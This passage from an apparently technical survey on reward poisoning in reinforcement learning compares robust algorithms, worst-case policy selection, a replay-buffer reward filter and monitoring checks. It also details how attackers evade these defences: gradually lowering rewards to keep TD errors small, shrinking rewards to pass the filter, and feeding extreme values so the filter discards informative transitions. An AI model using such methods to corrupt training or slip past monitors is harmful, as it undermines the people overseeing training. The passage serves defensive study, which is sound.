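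The table compares FPG with natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO that measures each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. It shows how the guaranteed loss in return scales with ε, leaving out constants.

| Learner and attack | Loss scales with | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Natural policy gradient, bounded false rewards | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
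| FPG, unbounded false rewards | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

FPG's bound halves when the share of corrupted episodes falls by a factor of 16. An earlier robust algorithm has a bound that grows with the number of corrupted episodes times the square root of the number of training rounds, so over a million rounds that bound becomes useless once the attacker corrupts about 1,000 episodes. FPG's guarantee still applies when the attacker corrupts a constant share of episodes.

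An attacker can limit how well any algorithm performs by making two tasks look the same when no single policy suits both. More data does not help the algorithm tell them apart. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker corrupts a fraction ε of episodes, the unavoidable loss in such a case is ε/2 of the largest possible return, or 0.5% when ε is 1%.

These guarantees require that Q-values are linear in a set of features, that there are few actions and that rewards have limited variance. They do not cover the neural version of FPG on the MuJoCo robot tasks, because a deep network's features change during training and the tasks have continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report strong results for that version on MuJoCo, and state that their approach learns as well as standard algorithms when there is no corruption.

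Xu and colleagues object that the MuJoCo tests only reversed the sign of the reward, a weak kind of attack that they warn can create false confidence. Reversals in randomly chosen episodes, like random reversals in an offline dataset, leave the best policy unchanged as long as they affect fewer than half of the episodes.

The objection also applies to the milder tests of surrogate rewards. As with noisy checkers, random errors that occur at the same rates everywhere do not change the best policy if J is positive and all episodes have the same length, so these tests mostly measure tolerance of noise.

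### Choosing a policy under suspicion

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) proposed a defence that protects the choice of policy without altering the rewards. The agent considers all the true rewards that an attacker could have changed into the observed ones, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

The idea is clearest when the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two actions with true rewards of 0.81 and 0.6, and the attacker wants the worse action to appear better by 0.03. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, it lowers the first reward by 0.12 and raises the second by 0.12, so the agent observes 0.69 and 0.72.

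If this attacker is known always to leave a lead of exactly 0.03, observed rewards of 0.69 and 0.72 are suspect. The true rewards could be 0.69 + x and 0.72 − x for any x from zero upwards, so always taking the second action could earn far less than taking the first. Choosing each action half the time earns 0.705 on average whatever x is, which is the best possible worst case. If x is 0.12, for example, this is 0.105 less than the first action earns and 0.105 more than the second. If there was no attack, it is 0.015 less than the second action earns.

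The defence can fail if the attacker does not follow the assumed rule. If the attacker leaves a lead of 0.04, an agent designed for a lead of exactly 0.03 treats the rewards as unaltered and takes the worse action. The agent must also find the best policy over a set of reward functions, which is much harder with neural networks than in this example.

According to *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Nika and colleagues treat online defence as a bandit game, a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs, and use algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For offline learning, Liu and colleagues use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result. This suits a fixed dataset in which the attacker can alter only a few records. The paper rates the computation needed as moderate for the online defence and very high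 for the offline one.

### Several environments, or a filter at the buffer

Bouhaddi and Adi change the training set-up instead. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* reports that they train the agent in several environments and use differences in variance to detect poisoning. This protects the data before they reach any part of the learner.

If the agent averages the final reward over five copies of the chain and the attacker controls one, the attacker has to lower the reward in that copy by about 1.3, instead of 0.26, to make the agent stop. A limit on the size of rewards could block a change that large. But averaging offers no protection if the attacker falsifies rewards after they leave the simulators, or corrupts a rater who scores all five copies. Running several environments also takes more computation even when there is no attack, and genuine differences between them may look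 like poisoning.

The wireless paper's defence needs much less computation. It protects a SAC agent from the paper's attack, which reverses or shrinks rewards whenever recent ones exceed a threshold. The defence first clips every reward to between −2 and 2. It then compares the clipped reward with the mean and standard deviation of previously accepted rewards, starting from ten clean ones. If the clipped reward is too many standard deviations from the mean, the defence discards the transition before it enters the replay buffer.

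With the attack threshold at 0.5, the defended agent kept a higher and steadier data rate than the undefended one. This test used only sign reversal, which is easy to spot. Suppose honest rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the filter accepts anything within two standard deviations of the mean, or 0.9 to 2.1. It would easily reject a reversed reward of −1.5, but it would accept a reward of 1.5 shrunk to 70% of its value, or 1.05. The shrunken reward would also lower the running mean, so a slightly smaller reward could pass next time.

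In this task, shrinking rewards suppressed learning more than reversing them did when the attack threshold was 1.8. One version of the attack drew the shrinking factor at random from 0.3 to 0.9. In the example above, the filter would accept half of those false rewards if the true reward was 1.5. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* argues that the filter should also handle biased shifts because it looks for statistical deviations, but it cannot catch small shifts within the accepted range.

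An attacker who knows about the filter could use it to keep informative transitions out of the buffer. If the attacker reports −100 for every final reward in the chain, the filter discards all of these transitions before they reach the buffer, so the agent never learns that leaving s3 earns a reward. If the network's initial estimates are near zero, the estimated value of "go" stays close to zero and the agent stops, as the attacker intended.

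The published comparison covers only attacked agents, with and without the filter, so it does not measure how the filter affects training on clean data. If honest rewards follow a normal distribution, a range of two standard deviations initially excludes about 5% of them, and a range of one excludes 32%. The measured spread then shrinks because only accepted rewards enter the statistics. In this idealised case, the wider range settles where it excludes about 15% of honest rewards, while the narrower one keeps narrowing. The narrower setting worked well in the test, but the calculation suggests that it could hinder learning in a task where the agent improves by learning from rare high rewards.

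This attack adapts to the agent's performance but not to the defence. The tests by Wang and by Chen used random errors, which adapt to neither. FPG's theorem covers an attacker who knows the algorithm, but its tests on neural networks used sign reversal, a much weaker attack. The distinction matters because even advanced defences for neural networks can fail against more sophisticated attacks, as Wu and colleagues note in their survey.

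### What monitoring can detect

Engineers can use monitoring to decide when to stop training and investigate, though it does not remove false rewards. TD errors are the quickest signal. If an attacker suddenly lowers the final reward in the chain by 0.3 after the agent has learned its value, the TD error jumps to −0.3, then fades as the critic learns the false reward. An attack that begins at the first step produces no such jump, because the critic has no earlier estimate based on the true reward.

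An attacker can also avoid the jump by lowering the reward gradually. If the final reward falls by a further 0.003 on every visit and the learning rate is 0.1, the learner's estimate follows with a small lag and the TD error settles at −0.03. After 100 visits, the reward is 0.3 too low, which is ten times the size of the TD error. Averaging the error over many visits to the same state might still show that it is consistently negative, but averaging over the whole task would probably hide this.

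Engineers can also record the critic's estimates for a fixed set of states. In the DQN example, the estimate at the end of the chain fell two target-network copies before the agent's choice changed, so this check could give early warning. But values also change during normal learning, and the size of a change is a poor measure of its harm. In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward can change every value greatly without changing the best policy, while in the chain a drop of 0.243 in one value reverses the choice. The differences between action values are therefore more informative than their overall level. Comparing the two critics of TD3 or SAC helps little, because both learn from the same false rewards.

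The strongest check is to measure the true reward through a channel that the attacker cannot reach. In the chain, this would show the return falling from 0.81 to 0.6. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, that drop is twice the standard error with about 23 test episodes. However, an agent poisoned from the beginning may never have earned 0.81, and without a clean run for comparison, engineers could mistake 0.6 for the best the agent can do.

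Comparing the reported return with the true return does not solve this problem. Once the agent stops at s1, it receives a true reward of 0.6, so the two returns match in almost every episode. The false reward appears only when exploration takes the agent to the end of the chain. The comparison should therefore include individual rewards from training, including those for exploratory moves. If 10% of moves are random, the attacker alters about 4.5% of all steps, and checking 100 random steps would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false reward. If the attacker alters only 0.5% of steps, the smallest budget in Xu and colleagues' experiments, engineers would have to check about 600 steps for a 95% chance of finding one.

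An agent with a backdoor can pass a test of its true return. Randomly checking training rewards against the independent channel could still expose the backdoor if that channel scores the same transitions. Delayed rewards need a different check that uses time stamps to verify more than the order in which the rewards arrived.

Spot checks also fail when there is no independent record to compare the reward against. If the reward is one person's opinion of an answer, a dishonest rating looks the same as an honest one from someone with unusual taste. A second rater can reveal disagreement, but only if the attacker does not influence both raters. Someone still has to decide which rater is right.
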